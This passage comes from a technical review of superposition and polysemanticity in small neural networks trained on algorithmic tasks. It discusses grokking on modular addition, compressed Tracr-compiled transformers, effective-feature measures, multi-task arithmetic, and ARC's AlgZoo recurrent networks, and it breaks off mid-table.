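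Trained neurons are also less pure than those in the theorem. When Morwani and colleagues trained a ReLU network with an ordinary weight penalty, a typical neuron had about 90% of its power at one frequency. Another explanation for this specialisation, from He and colleagues, is that frequencies within a neuron compete during training, and the one with the best combination of initial strength and phase grows fastest. However, *A Counterexample to Fourier Alignment in Single-Neuron Modular Addition* (Memana, 2026) shows that a network with just one neuron need not settle on one frequency, though such a network is far narrower than the margin theorem requires.

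### The same network while it memorises

A network can also learn its training examples without learning to add. Nanda and colleagues trained on 30% of the 12,769 possible pairs, or about 3,830. The network memorised them within about 1,400 passes through the training set, built the trigonometric algorithm over the next 8,000, and then removed what it had memorised. Its accuracy on unseen pairs jumped only in this last phase, a late jump known as grokking. Barez and colleagues review one explanation, which is that the general solution replaces the memorised one because it is more efficient under weight decay.

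During memorisation, each training pair, such as "a is 17 and b is 92", could be a separate feature. There would then be about 30 features per dimension of the residual stream and more than seven per neuron. These features would also be ideal for sharing dimensions and neurons, because each is active on only one of the 3,830 training inputs and no two are ever active together.

Henighan, Carter and colleagues (2023), in *Superposition, Memorization, and Double Descent*, found this kind of sharing in the toy model that compresses and reconstructs lists of features. They used 10,000 features, each active 0.1% of the time, and only two dimensions, and varied the number T of training examples. With few examples, the feature directions looked disordered, but the stored examples formed a regular polygon with T corners, so each example had 2/T of a dimension. With many examples, the network stored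 five of the features as a pentagon and largely ignored the rest. Between these two cases, the network's error on new data rose and then fell as T increased.

In an experiment published with that paper, Adam Jermyn found that the switch to general features came when each feature had appeared about ten times in the training data. Changing the weight decay did not affect this threshold. Jermyn also repeated one example five times in a set of 30,000, and the network stored that example alongside four general features, so the same layer can hold both memorised examples and general features.

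Applying this toy model to modular addition is an analogy. Nanda and colleagues did not look for directions belonging to individual pairs, but they found that during memorisation, the loss on the training pairs fell even with the five frequencies the network later used removed from the scores. The network was therefore fitting those pairs in some other way. *Progress report on a Toy Model Of Memorization* (2025) gives a second hint, from a network that had learned a random table of bits in few dimensions. That network spread the solution across all its neurons and stored about two bits per weight. At that rate, 3,830 answers modulo 113 would need about 13,000 weights. The addition network has more than 200,000, so it has ample capacity to memorise many more pairs than it has dimensions.

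The premise that an algorithmic task needs few features therefore applies to the finished algorithm. Early in training, a network of the same width on the same task may have far more features than dimensions.

### How few directions remain

Mehendale and Chopra (2026), in *Subspace Crystallization in Grokking*, measured the change by deleting directions from weight matrices. Any weight matrix is a sum of parts that each act along a single direction and can be ranked by strength. They kept only the strongest parts of one matrix at a time and counted how many were needed to keep the network's outputs within 10% of their original values. Their transformer added modulo 97 and had the same width and number of neurons as Nanda and colleagues' network.

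Across 29 runs that grokked, the main weight matrices needed 27 to 53 directions 3,000 steps before test accuracy reached 95%, and 8 to 13 at the end of training. The embedding then used about four frequencies, which should require eight directions, so the measured count agrees well with the prediction. Runs that memorised without grokking still needed many more directions. For example, their weights into the MLP layer needed 68 to 84 directions to hold 99% of their total squared strength, compared with 18 in runs that grokked.

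The narrowing comes with the general solution or after it, so it probably doesn't produce that solution. Every run memorised its data within 250 steps. Effective rank, which measures how many directions the weights into the MLP layer use, fell fastest about 900 steps after the 95% mark, whether a run reached that mark early or late. *At-Grok Is Not Converged* (2026) reports a much longer lag for the embedding, about 20,000 steps. It also reports that a measure based on Fourier structure reaches its final level before grokking, so the timing depends on the measure used.

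Mehendale and Chopra also limited the embedding to 32, 24, 16 or 8 directions from the start. The finished solution needs only about eight, but 15 of these 20 runs failed to grok, while all five runs with the same construction and no limit succeeded. One run in five succeeded at 32 directions and four in five at 24, so the results do not locate a threshold. They do suggest that a network may need more dimensions to find the algorithm than to run it, which we would miss by comparing the width only with the features of the finished network.

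A second network in the same study had one hidden layer of 128 squaring neurons and was trained to minimise the squared error against a target of 1 for the right answer and 0 for every other. It also learned to add modulo 97, but it used about 45 of the 48 frequencies and needed 122 to 127 of its 128 directions. The loss function explains much of the difference. Matching the target exactly requires every frequency, and leaving one out changes the output by about 14%. With a loss that mainly rewards giving the right answer the highest score, the number of directions needed fell to between 70 and 81 by the end of training.

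It is unclear whether the squared-error network has spare dimensions. Its 128 neurons receive 180 waves, a cosine and a sine for each of the two input numbers at each of 45 frequencies. That leaves fewer than three neurons per frequency on average, too few to hold four waves at right angles. Even so, each neuron was close to having a single frequency. Counting only the waves of a + b that the output needs gives 90, which fit in 128 dimensions. Google Research states that an MLP that has properly learned modular addition contains no superposition. Whether this is true depends on which waves count as features, and it may not hold for every such MLP.

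### A second count: combining permutations

Modular addition is one of a family of tasks called group composition. A group is a set of operations you can combine and undo, such as the 120 ways of reordering five objects. In *A Toy Model of Universality*, Chughtai, Chan and Nanda (2023) trained a network with 256-dimensional embeddings and 128 hidden neurons to take two reorderings and output the single reordering equivalent to doing both.

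The network assigned a matrix to each reordering and multiplied the matrices. Mathematicians call such an assignment a representation. In modular addition, which adds numbers on a circle, the representations are rotations. This network used two representations. One gives each reordering a single number, +1 or −1, and takes one direction. The other uses 4 × 4 matrices, whose 16 entries take 16 directions. Together they take 17 directions, while a table with an independent entry for every reordering could take 120. Each active neuron served only one representation, with 7 for the single number and 119 for the larger matrices. The other 2 neurons were always off.

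As with frequencies, the number of representations varied between runs that differed only in their random starting weights. Transformers consistently learned fewer representations than MLPs, despite having more parameters. Morwani and colleagues' margin theory predicts that a network with at least 1,190 squaring neurons would use all six useful representations of this group, which take up 119 directions.

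Chughtai and colleagues also varied the hidden layer from 32 to 256 neurons and found that network size had no noticeable effect on which representations the networks learned. But in some small networks, the one-number representation disappeared late in training and was replaced by a larger one that generalised better. Both representations are active on every input, and the theory of dense features predicts that a network short of dimensions will drop one such representation to make room for another.

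## Squeezing algorithmic networks and giving them more tasks

Training determined which features Chughtai and colleagues' networks used, so it is hard to tell what a narrower layer changed. A cleaner test is to start with a network whose features researchers know in advance and remove dimensions. If the features were separate only because the network had spare dimensions, they should start to overlap.

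### Compiling a program into a transformer

Tracr (Lindner, Kramár and colleagues, 2023) is a compiler that makes such networks without training, by turning a short program into the weights of a transformer. The programs are written in RASP, a language whose operations match the parts of a transformer. Operations applied to each item of a sequence separately become MLP layers, and operations that move or average information across positions become attention layers.

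The compiler gives each variable in the program its own part of the residual stream, orthogonal to all the others, and reserves it throughout the network. A numerical variable takes one dimension, while a categorical variable takes one for each possible value, with exactly one of them active at a time.

One example program computes, at each position, the fraction of letters so far that are x. Its compiled network has 14 dimensions, 12 of which hold the inputs, such as flags for the letter and for the position. An MLP layer writes a 1 in the 13th dimension if the letter is x. An attention layer then averages that value over the positions so far and writes the result in the 14th.

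A compiled network is useful because researchers know every feature and its direction, so they can see what happens to each one when the network has to fit into fewer dimensions. It is not evidence that training separates features, because the compiler separates them by construction.

### What compression dropped and what it shared

Lindner and colleagues narrowed the residual stream with a single matrix W. Every component writes to the narrow stream through W and reads from it through Wᵀ. They froze all the other weights and trained W by gradient descent. The loss combined the error in the final answer with the squared difference between each layer's output and the same layer's output in the original network.

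The letter-counting network worked about as well with six dimensions as with 14, and got worse below six. At eight dimensions, compression had treated its features differently:

- The input flag for x, the variable that marks an x and the running fraction mostly kept their own dimensions. These are the variables the task depends on most directly.
- The flags for the letters a, b and c, which the task does not need, disappeared.
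- Other variables, such as the flags for position, shared dimensions.

If the network discarded only those three flags, it had 11 variables left in eight dimensions, so some had to overlap. Squeezing an algorithmic network can therefore make its features share dimensions.

This sharing was unusually easy, though, because only one position flag is up at a time. Three such flags can point 120° apart in a plane, as in the three-feature example at the start. The flag that is up then reads 1 and the other two read −0.5, so adding 0.5 and dividing by 1.5 recovers all three exactly. In general, n flags of which exactly one is up need only n − 1 dimensions. The input flag for x also overlapped with the variable that marks an x, which carries the same information. Some of the overlap thus removed redundancy that the compiler had introduced, without causing any interference.

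Compression had a different effect on a second network, compiled from a sorting program. For each number in a list, the program counts how many others are smaller, which gives the number's place in the sorted list, and then moves it there. For the list 3 1 2, the counts are 2, 0 and 1. The compiled network has a flag for each possible place. After compression it still sorted almost perfectly, but its layers' outputs had a cosine similarity of only about 0.8 with the originals, where 1 would mean the same direction. Lindner and colleagues traced the difference to the place variable, which the compressed network seems to store as a number along one dimension.

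So a network with too few dimensions can also switch to a representation with fewer features. These networks had little freedom to do so because only W could change, whereas a network trained from scratch with a narrow layer could change its whole algorithm.

### Effective features

Lindner and colleagues could inspect the overlaps directly because they had written the features down. In most networks, the features have to be found first. Bereska, Tzifa-Kratira and colleagues (2025) proposed a measure for such networks in *Superposition as Lossy Compression*.

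They start with a sparse autoencoder, a second network that learns to rebuild a layer's activations by adding up a few directions from a long list, called its dictionary. Its loss is the error of the rebuilt activations plus a penalty on the total strength of the directions it uses. The rest is arithmetic:

1. Add up the strength of each dictionary direction over many inputs, and divide by the total for all directions. This gives its share, pᵢ.
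2. Compute the entropy of the shares, H = −Σ pᵢ log pᵢ, which is higher when the shares are more even.
3. Take the exponential, F = eᴴ. This is the number of effective features.
4. Divide by the number of neurons or dimensions in the layer: ψ = F/N.

Four directions with equal shares give F = 4. If one has 70% of the total and the other three have 10% each, F is about 2.6. In a layer with two neurons, ψ would be 2 in the first case and 1.3 in the second.

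Bereska and colleagues interpret F as the smallest number of neurons that could carry the features without interference, and treat ψ above 1 as superposition. To check the measure, they trained 100 toy models that squeezed 20 features into five neurons, at many levels of sparsity. The values from the autoencoder correlated at 0.94 with the values from the toy models' weights.

However, F depends only on the features' shares of total activity, not their directions, so ψ does not always track superposition. Suppose a layer of 20 dimensions has ten features with 9% of the activity each and 100 rare ones with 0.1% each. F is then about 17 and ψ about 0.87, although 110 features in 20 dimensions must overlap. The measure gives the least weight to rare features, which in theory are the ones that share dimensions.

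The opposite error can also occur. The strengths in this autoencoder cannot be negative, so a single feature that takes positive and negative values, such as a cosine, needs two dictionary directions. One cosine in one dimension can therefore have a ψ of 2 even though no other feature shares that dimension.

### Squeezing list reversal and sorting

Bereska and colleagues used the measure on two tasks, reversing and sorting lists of up to five numbers from 1 to 5. They studied networks compiled with Tracr and transformers trained from scratch. Their compression followed Lindner and colleagues' method but added a ReLU, as in the toy model, which should have made it easier for features to share dimensions.

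The compiled network for reversal began with 45 dimensions and a ψ of about 0.3. As the network was narrowed, ψ rose to 1 and then stopped rising. Beyond that point, F fell in step with the width, and accuracy declined and then collapsed. Sorting followed the same pattern. The compiled and trained networks both settled at about 12 effective features for reversal and 10 for sorting.

ψ rises from 0.3 to 1 simply because the width falls. The same 12 features give a ψ of 0.27 in 45 dimensions and 1 in 12 dimensions, so the rise does not mean that the features were moving closer together. Below 12 dimensions, a network that could share dimensions would have kept its 12 features and pushed ψ above 1, but these networks lost features.

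That matches the earlier prediction for dense features, and Bereska and colleagues suggest density as the likely cause. Operations on sequences need mostly the same features on every input, so features that shared a dimension would constantly interfere. If this is right, a wide layer is only part of the reason algorithmic networks are clean.

The explanation is a conjecture, because the experiment varied the width of the layer and not the density of the features. It also isn't obvious that the features are dense, because that depends on how we describe them. With five possible numbers, the feature "this number is 3" is active at about a fifth of positions, which makes it sparse. In the earlier calculation with two independent features, dropping one at that density adds more than four times as much loss as sharing. If we instead describe the number by a few coordinates that together distinguish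 its five values, the features are dense, because those coordinates are in use at every position.

Another possible explanation is that compression may have already removed everything redundant, leaving only variables that the network needs to be exactly right. Sharing could also have gone undetected, since ψ can stay below 1 when rare features overlap, and Bereska and colleagues measured only the final layer. The overlaps directly visible in Lindner and colleagues' letter-counting network are a reason to take this second possibility seriously.

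### Squeezing sparse language features

The density explanation would be more convincing if squeezing sparse features had the opposite result. Korznikov, Dontsov and Tutubalina (2026) tried something close to this in *Sparse Transformer*. They trained a small language model on children's stories and allowed only eight of the 8,192 neurons in each MLP layer to be active at a time, so the average neuron was active on about one token in a thousand.

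They then trained an ordinary MLP with 1,024 neurons to reproduce the outputs of one of these layers, which it did with a normalised squared error of 0.078. Each neuron in this narrower layer was shared by many of the original neurons, with about 150 of them accounting for 80% of the activity associated with it. One neuron responded to "own" by promoting words for body parts and to "upon" by promoting expressions of time.

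When the networks were squeezed, very sparse features shared neurons, while the features for reversing and sorting lists disappeared. The density explanation predicts this, but the experiments differ in other ways. The narrower language layer only had to approximate the original, whereas a reversed or sorted list is either right or wrong. The experiments also used different measures, and features can share neurons without overlapping in direction.

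That last difference may explain why Korznikov and colleagues found that original neurons that often fired together ended up on more similar sets of new neurons than those that rarely did. In the toy models of Elhage and colleagues, features that were active together tended to have perpendicular directions. Both can be true, since two perpendicular directions can use the same neurons.

Width also affected overlap in graph neural networks, which process data such as molecules or social networks. *Spectral Superposition* summarises work by Pertl and colleagues in which the overlap between feature directions went through distinct phases as the width changed.

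### The same measure during grokking and in a language model

Bereska and colleagues also followed F while a network learned to add modulo 53. The network, with 12 dimensions for each input number and 48 hidden neurons, was much smaller than the one Nanda and colleagues studied. It trained on 40% of the 2,809 possible pairs, or about 23 pairs per hidden neuron.

F dropped sharply when the network began to generalise. Bereska and colleagues compared F with the local learning coefficient, which measures a network's complexity based on how the loss responds to small changes in the weights. The coefficient declined smoothly, though the two had a correlation of 0.91 over training.

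The drop in F fits the earlier account, in which a network stores many separate pairs and then replaces them with a few waves. Bereska and colleagues describe the memorised features as superposed. But the drop shows only that activity became concentrated in fewer dictionary directions. It is evidence of superposition only if F was above 48 beforehand, and even then the autoencoder may have counted some waves twice.

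The experiment is also a small test of squeezing. Twelve dimensions can hold at most six of the 26 frequencies available modulo 53 at right angles to one another, but the network still learned to add. Most of Mehendale and Chopra's networks with a limited embedding failed to grok. Bereska and colleagues report only one run, with a different architecture, so it doesn't overturn that result, but it does show that a network can find the algorithm with a narrow embedding.

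For contrast, they measured Pythia-70M, a language model with 70 million parameters. They report that its second MLP layer, which they number 1, peaks at 10,000 effective features, or 20 times the number of neurons. They get 20 by dividing by 512, the width of the layer's output. An MLP's hidden layer is usually about four times as wide, and dividing by that width would give about 5.

Elsewhere, the paper gives 5,600 effective features for the same layer, calculated from about 21,000 dictionary directions that were active at least once. It does not reconcile this with its other figure. With 5,600 features, the ratio is about 11 for the output and a little under 3 for a hidden layer four times as wide.

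| Layer | Effective features, F | Width, N | ψ |
|---|---|---|---|
| List reversal, as compiled | about 12 | 45 | about 0.3 |
| List reversal, narrowed to the limit | about 12 | 12 | about 1 |
| Pythia-70M, MLP layer 1 (lower figure) | 5,600 | 512 | about 11 |
| Pythia-70M, MLP layer 1 (higher figure) | 10,000 | 512 | about 20 |

All of these ratios for Pythia are above 1, as the argument from spare dimensions predicts. Their size is less reliable, because F depends on the size of the dictionary and the strength of the penalty, and the autoencoders had 100 dictionary directions for the list tasks but 32,768 for Pythia. In a test on another small task, F levelled off as the dictionary grew if the penalty was strong enough, but kept growing if the penalty was weak.

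Bereska and colleagues call these findings preliminary and exploratory, and recommend comparing only layers measured in the same way. They make a partial exception for the list tasks, where the limit at F = N was so consistent that they think the counts may be meaningful in absolute terms. The evidence on squeezing still comes from only two closely related tasks.

### What more tasks should do

Giving a network more tasks can also use up its spare capacity. In 2022, Nanda suggested training a network on several algorithmic tasks that researchers already understand, and asked whether it would show superposition.

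The effect of adding tasks on superposition pressure should depend on whether each input requires only one task. Suppose each input requires one of k equally common tasks. A feature that only one task uses is then active on at most 1/k of inputs, however dense it is within that task. Adding tasks therefore adds features and makes them sparser, and both changes raise superposition pressure.

In Scherlis and colleagues' model, sharing can be worthwhile when kurtosis is above 3, which gives a rough idea of how fast this happens. A cosine that is always in use has a kurtosis of 1.5. If it is zero on all but 1/k of inputs, its average square and average fourth power both shrink by a factor of k, which raises its kurtosis to 1.5k. The product of two cosines, used equally rarely, has a kurtosis of 2.25k. Suppose also that each task needs ten directions of its own, as modular addition did with five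 frequencies.

| Tasks taking turns | Active on | Kurtosis of a cosine | Kurtosis of a product | Directions needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100% of inputs | 1.5 | 2.25 | 10 |
| 2 | 50% | 3 | 4.5 | 20 |
| 4 | 25% | 6 | 9 | 40 |
| 13 | 8% | 19.5 | 29.25 | 130 |

Two or three tasks are enough to make the features sparse, but a layer of width 128 has room for the features of 12 tasks. Features should therefore stay separate in a wide network with a few tasks and overlap only when the layer is narrow or there are many tasks.

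The features that overlap should also come from different tasks. Features of one task are active together, so they would interfere if they overlapped. If the network does only one task at a time, features of different tasks are never active together, so they can use the same dimensions as long as the network ignores the readings for the task it is not doing. Elhage and colleagues saw this arrangement in a toy model trained on two sets of features.

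None of this follows if the network performs every task on every input, because adding tasks then increases the number of features but leaves each one as dense as before. A network that runs out of capacity should lose features and get worse at some task. Nanda's own example was of this kind, with one output for modular addition and another for modular subtraction. Those tasks would also share many features, because the network can compute cos(w(a−b)) from the same products of waves as cos(w(a+b)) by changing a minus sign to a plus.

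### Three kinds of arithmetic at once

Xu (2026), in *The Geometry of Multi-Task Grokking*, trained small transformers on two or three tasks modulo 97. The tasks were addition, multiplication and, in the three-task version, the sum of two squares. The networks had two layers, a residual stream of width 128 and a separate set of output weights for each task. They learned all of their tasks when trained with weight decay, usually multiplication first, but never generalised without it.

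Every pair of numbers went to all of the outputs, and the loss was the sum of the tasks' losses. Each task therefore ran on every input, so the 1/k prediction does not apply. The networks probably also had spare dimensions. Mehendale and Chopra's transformer for addition modulo 97 needed only about eight directions in its embedding, and three tasks of that size would take about 24 of the 128 dimensions. If so, the tasks had little pressure to share dimensions, both because they always ran together and because there was room for all of them.

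Xu nevertheless reports superposition, but notes that the word is used there in a different sense. Xu recorded the weights throughout training and calculated the main directions in which they had moved. Each direction is a pattern of change across all of the roughly 300,000 weights. Xu then rebuilt the trained network from its starting weights, using as few of these directions as possible. Getting every task above 90% accuracy took about four to six directions on average in the three-task networks, and five to eight in the two-task ones. Xu concludes that several algorithms overlap in a small subspace of the weights.

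These directions are not features, and their number does not measure how many features share a dimension. A straight line connects any network's starting weights to its final ones, so a single direction could in principle rebuild the network, however many tasks the network performs. The number Xu found depends on the path training took and on how precisely the weights must reach their final values. They have to be very precise, because stopping 5% short or going 5% too far reduced accuracy to chance.

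Two other measurements address the question more directly. First, the output weights for different tasks had cosine similarities near zero, which Xu takes as evidence that the tasks read from separate directions. Each task has 97 × 128 = 12,416 output weights. If the comparison treats each task's weights as one long list, two random lists would typically have a similarity of about 0.009 in magnitude, and the three-task networks stayed within about 0.01 of zero. Two tasks could produce that result while reading from the same dimensions in unrelated ways.

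Second, Xu reduced the change in each weight matrix to its strongest 64 directions, and accuracy fell to chance. The tasks together may fill most of the 128 dimensions, but the drop could also have another cause. Weight decay erases the random starting weights during training, and that erasure is part of the change. Leaving out half of the directions therefore puts some of the random weights back, which could ruin the network even if its algorithms use few dimensions.

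Xu's study shows that one small network can learn three kinds of modular arithmetic. It doesn't settle Nanda's question of whether the features for these tasks share dimensions in the activations.

### Tasks that take turns

*On the creation of narrow AI* (Michaud, Parker-Sartori and Tegmark, 2025) uses a task in which the input determines what to compute. Each input has control bits and data bits, and each control bit is assigned its own small set of data bits. The control bits select which sets to use, and the network has to compute whether the number of ones in those sets is odd or even.

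One experiment used six control bits, each with a set of three data bits. The network trained on each set separately, on the first three sets combined, and on the last three combined. If these eight kinds of input were equally common, each set mattered on a quarter of inputs.

Michaud and colleagues then tried to remove neurons so that the network kept the first combination and lost the second. They often could not separate the two completely. Even after they had removed as many neurons as they could without losing the first combination, a little retraining could still restore some ability on the second. The degree of entanglement depended on the random starting weights and the network's width, and in some networks the two combinations could be completely separated.

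The neurons could be entangled because the two combinations shared dimensions. They could also be entangled because the network had plenty of room and no pressure to keep its tasks on separate neurons, which is the explanation Michaud and colleagues emphasise. They did not measure whether the feature directions overlapped, so the result doesn't distinguish between these explanations. Further training with a penalty that favours using fewer neurons permanently removed the second combination. But that training used only examples of the first, so it doesn't show that both could have stayed in the network on separate neurons.

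Bereska and colleagues' measurements on a similar task show that more entangled neurons don't necessarily mean more superposition. They trained networks on three parity tasks, with each input calling for exactly one of them, and varied the amount of dropout. Other researchers had found that dropout makes neurons more polysemantic, because each feature has to be spread over several neurons to remain available when some are dropped. Yet dropout lowered F by up to half, most sharply in narrow networks. Bereska and colleagues suggest that the redundant copies take up capacity, so the layer represents fewer features even as its neurons become harder to interpret.

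A direct test of the 1/k prediction would train two copies of a network on the same unrelated tasks, one doing every task on every input and the other doing only the task selected by a control token, and then narrow both. If density prevents sharing, the first copy should lose features and start to fail when it runs out of dimensions, while the second should keep working at smaller widths by overlapping the features of different tasks.

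## Whether separate directions make a network readable

The squeezing experiments tested whether features have their own directions. The argument's fourth premise is that a network becomes readable once they do. But researchers usually judge readability one neuron at a time, and individual neurons can look hard to interpret even when the features' directions are perfectly separate.

### Features at an angle to the neurons

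In the two-feature layer from the opening section, both neurons are polysemantic only because the features lie at 45° to the neuron axes. Before any nonlinearity, the neurons hold 0.71(x₁ + x₂) and 0.71(x₁ − x₂). Shi and colleagues point out that turning the axes back by 45° recovers x₁ and x₂ exactly from these values.

Rotating the axes can fix polysemanticity caused by orthogonal features that are not aligned with neurons, but it cannot remove superposition. Three features spaced 120° apart in a plane have a pairwise cosine similarity of −0.5 however the axes are rotated. Superposition can also occur in a residual stream, which has no neurons and therefore no polysemantic ones.

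A ReLU makes the rotated layer less harmless:

| x₁ | x₂ | Neurons before the ReLU | Neurons after the ReLU |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0.71, 0.71 | 0.71, 0.71 |
| 0 | 1 | 0.71, −0.71 | 0.71, 0 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.71, 0 | 0.71, 0 |

The last two inputs now look the same, so training favors aligning the features with the neurons. How strongly it does so depends on how often the features are active together. If they never are, 1.41 times the second neuron gives exactly x₁, and 1.41 times the difference between the neurons gives exactly x₂. Two independent features that are each active 5% of the time are active together on only one input in 400, so training has little error to correct.

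Spare neurons further weaken the reason to give each feature its own neuron. A third neuron that receives 0.71(x₂ − x₁) keeps what the ReLU removed from the second, so the layer can again represent every combination of x₁ and x₂. With spare neurons, a network can therefore separate the features, but it can also mix them without losing information.

Some computations work by mixing their inputs. A network can multiply x and y by squaring their sum and their difference, because xy = ((x + y)² − (x − y)²)/4. Each squaring neuron responds to both numbers, even though the network has only two numbers to represent. The modular addition network multiplies its waves in a similar way, and its neurons made sense only after a Fourier change of basis.

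Even when the directions are separate, a reader therefore still has to find them. This means finding a rotation, which has one angle in two dimensions but 8,128 in 128 dimensions. Modular addition was readable partly because mathematicians already knew the right axes.

### Features that collide by chance

Rotation leaves the features at right angles, but neurons can also become polysemantic because feature directions overlap, even when there is room for all of them. Lecomte, Thaman and colleagues (2024) call this incidental polysemanticity in *What Causes Polysemanticity?*, because it depends on the random starting weights and the course of training and is not needed for a low loss.

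Their network resembles the toy model of Elhage and colleagues, but it has at least as many hidden neurons (m) as features (n). Exactly one feature is active on each input. The loss also includes a penalty λ on the sum of the absolute weights, which in this set-up equals the total activity of the neurons.

That penalty favours aligning features with individual neurons. For a direction of length 1, the penalty is 1 if the direction lies along a neuron axis and 1.41 if it lies at 45° to two of them. Ordinary weight decay penalises the sum of squares, which is 1 in both cases, so in a linear layer it favours neither direction.

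Training then works as a contest among the weights of each feature:

1. The pull towards representing the feature makes each weight grow in proportion to its size, at a rate of 1 minus the squared length of the feature's direction.
2. The penalty shrinks every weight by the same fixed amount, λ.
3. Large weights therefore grow and small ones die. With a growth rate of 0.1 and λ = 0.01, a weight of 0.3 gains 0.02 per unit of training time, while a weight of 0.05 loses 0.005.
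4. As the direction gets longer, the growth rate falls and the threshold for survival rises, until a single neuron is left.

The winner is usually the neuron whose initial weight happens to be largest. Two features have the same winner with probability 1/m. If their weights on that neuron have the same sign, each feature activates the other's output, and this interference pushes one of them off the neuron. If the signs are opposite, the ReLU removes this interference, so both features stay, and the neuron represents one when it is positive and the other when it is negative.

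A network with n features and m neurons has about n²/2 pairs of features. Each pair ends up sharing a neuron with probability 1/(2m), so the expected number of polysemantic neurons is about n²/(4m). Experiments with 256 features and between 256 and 4,096 neurons agreed well with this formula, which predicts 64 polysemantic neurons in a network of 256 neurons and 4 in a network of 4,096. Reducing the expected number to one would take 16,384 neurons, or 64 per feature.

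By this count, having as many dimensions as features is far from sufficient. But the result depends on two conditions. First, something must favour having few active neurons. Lecomte and colleagues find that either an explicit penalty or noise in the neurons can do this. Second, the colliding features must not occur together, because their opposite weights would then cancel.

The cosines and sines of modular addition don't meet the second condition, so a collision between them would hurt the network's performance from the start. Flags for individual numbers and for memorised training pairs do meet it, so these could collide without hurting performance.

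Such a collision also meets the two conditions that Shi and colleagues set for superposition, even when the layer has room to spare, because the two directions overlap and a ReLU can recover both features. To distinguish chance collisions from crowding, they propose the packing degree, the number of recoverable features per dimension. It exceeds 1 only when the layer holds more features than it has dimensions, so a layer with chance collisions and room to spare stays at or below 1.

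### The same loss with readable and unreadable neurons

In *Engineering Monosemanticity in Toy Models*, Jermyn, Schiefer and Hubinger (2022) found a wider range of solutions. They mixed 512 sparse features, about eight of them active at a time, into 64 input dimensions. They then trained a network to recover the features using one hidden layer of 1,024 neurons, two for every feature.

Networks trained with different learning rates reached the same loss with very different neurons. A neuron counted as monosemantic if one feature accounted for more than 99.9% of its summed responses to single features. At the highest learning rate, 503 of the 512 features had exactly one monosemantic neuron, five had two, and the other four had neurons that were nearly monosemantic. At low learning rates, many neurons responded to most of the features.

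The monosemantic neurons had negative biases, which keep a neuron inactive unless its input is strong. When Jermyn and colleagues started all biases near −1 and let them decay slowly, training produced mostly monosemantic solutions at every learning rate they tried. Width had made these solutions available, but the starting point and the learning rate determined whether training reached them.

The experiment also comes close to a controlled test of the fourth premise, since the task, the width and the loss were the same throughout. Jermyn and colleagues could explain the monosemantic networks. When a feature has one neuron, that neuron balances recovering the feature against suppressing interference. When a feature has two, they jointly detect whether it is present and then estimate its strength. About 65 neurons remained polysemantic, one more than the number of input dimensions, and these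 mainly computed a linear adjustment to the output. The researchers could not explain the highly polysemantic networks with any technique they tried, including sorting the neurons by similarity and clamping their values.

This supports the premise more for neurons than for directions, because Jermyn and colleagues did not report whether the features in the polysemantic networks overlapped or merely lay at an angle to the neurons. The result also suggests that a network can be readable even with some polysemantic neurons, provided that they do something simple.

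Two variations limit the result. When the task was to output the absolute value of each feature, the more monosemantic networks had a lower loss, so more and less monosemantic solutions do not always perform equally well. And when features became so common that a typical input contained about 128 of them, twice the number of input dimensions, almost no monosemantic neurons remained, even though the hidden layer still had two neurons per feature. The features could no longer be recovered exactly from the input, and a wide hidden layer could not change that.

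Recurrent networks, which read a sequence one item at a time and carry a hidden state forward, give another reason to expect mixing. *Low-Dimensional Manifolds Support Multiplexed Integrations in Recurrent Neural Networks* (2020) describes networks that kept several running totals at once. Every neuron took part in several totals, although nothing in the training rewarded this. The explanation is that mixed solutions are far more common than solutions in which each neuron takes part in only one total. Even in two dimensions, only four of all the possible rotations line both features up with the neurons.

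### A network with 432 parameters

These cases show that having enough dimensions to give each feature its own direction does not guarantee that each neuron represents a single feature. They leave open whether a small network that performs a simple task might be hard to interpret for some deeper reason. The hardest example so far is *AlgZoo*, a collection of recurrent networks and transformers that the Alignment Research Center (ARC) released in January 2026. The networks have between 8 and 1,408 parameters, and each performs an algorithmic task.

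In the task that ARC studied most, a recurrent network reads a list of numbers and has to give the position of the second-largest. For the list 0.3, 1.2, −0.5, 0.9, the answer is the fourth position. At each step, the new state is ReLU(W_hh·h + W_hi·x), where h is the old state and x is the number just read. After the last number, a third matrix turns the state into one score per position. With 16 hidden neurons and lists of ten numbers, the parameters are:

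- 16 × 1 = 16 weights from the input to the neurons
- 16 × 16 = 256 weights from the neurons to one another
- 10 × 16 = 160 weights from the neurons to the scores

The network has 432 weights and no biases. It gives the right position for 95.3% of lists of numbers drawn from a normal distribution, compared with 10% for random guessing.

The smallest version, with two neurons and lists of two numbers, provides an example of a complete reading. ARC built an idealised copy by hand in which the first neuron ends at ReLU(x₁ − x₀) and the second at ReLU(x₀ − x₁). For the list 3, 5, the state goes from (3, 0) to (2, 0), and the active first neuron makes the network choose the first position, which holds the smaller number. The trained network does nearly the same and is wrong on about one in 13,000 lists.

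A network with four neurons that takes lists of three items has 4 + 16 + 12 = 32 parameters. ARC believes it more or less fully understands this network, which is right 98.5% of the time. ARC does not claim this for the network with 432 parameters.

### ARC's standard of explanation

ARC uses "understand" in an unusually strict sense. For ARC, an explanation of a network is a mechanistic estimate of how well it performs, which means an estimate derived from the weights and not just from running the network on examples and counting successes. ARC judges these estimates in two ways.

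One test compares the estimate with random sampling. Running the large network on 10,000 random lists estimates its accuracy to within about 0.2 percentage points. A good explanation should come at least as close for the same amount of computation. The other test, surprise accounting, adds up, in bits, the coincidences that an explanation has to take from the weights without deriving them. ARC counts a network as fully understood when this total is no larger than the number of bits of optimisation used to select the network.

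For the two-neuron network, the sum is 40 bits. Checking the signs of all ten weights, and whether four of them are larger or smaller than 1 in magnitude, takes 14 bits. Checking which of two coefficients is larger in four regions of the input takes 4 bits. Checking that the coefficients agree to about one part in 2¹¹ in two further regions takes 22 bits. ARC finds it plausible that training had to supply about 40 bits.

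Going through the regions one by one stops working in larger networks. Sixteen neurons over ten steps have 160 on-or-off states. Most combinations of these states never occur, but ARC still expects the number of regions to grow exponentially with the number of steps.

Hardly any interpretability research meets this standard or is meant to. Nanda and colleagues supported their account of modular addition by measuring how much variance it explained and by removing parts of the network. They did not derive the network's accuracy from its weights. So the contrast between a readable network with more than 200,000 parameters and an unreadable one with 432 arises partly because they were judged by different tests. The contrast remains under the looser test, because most of the smaller network's neurons still lack a description.

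### What people have read in it

ARC found a clean group of five neurons. Neurons 2 and 4 take almost no input from the others and together keep track of the largest number so far:

| Number read | Neuron 2 | Neuron 4 | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 1.2 | 0.5 | 0.7 | 1.2 |
| 0.8 | 1.2 | 0 | 1.2 |
| 1.5 | 1.2 | 0.3 | 1.5 |

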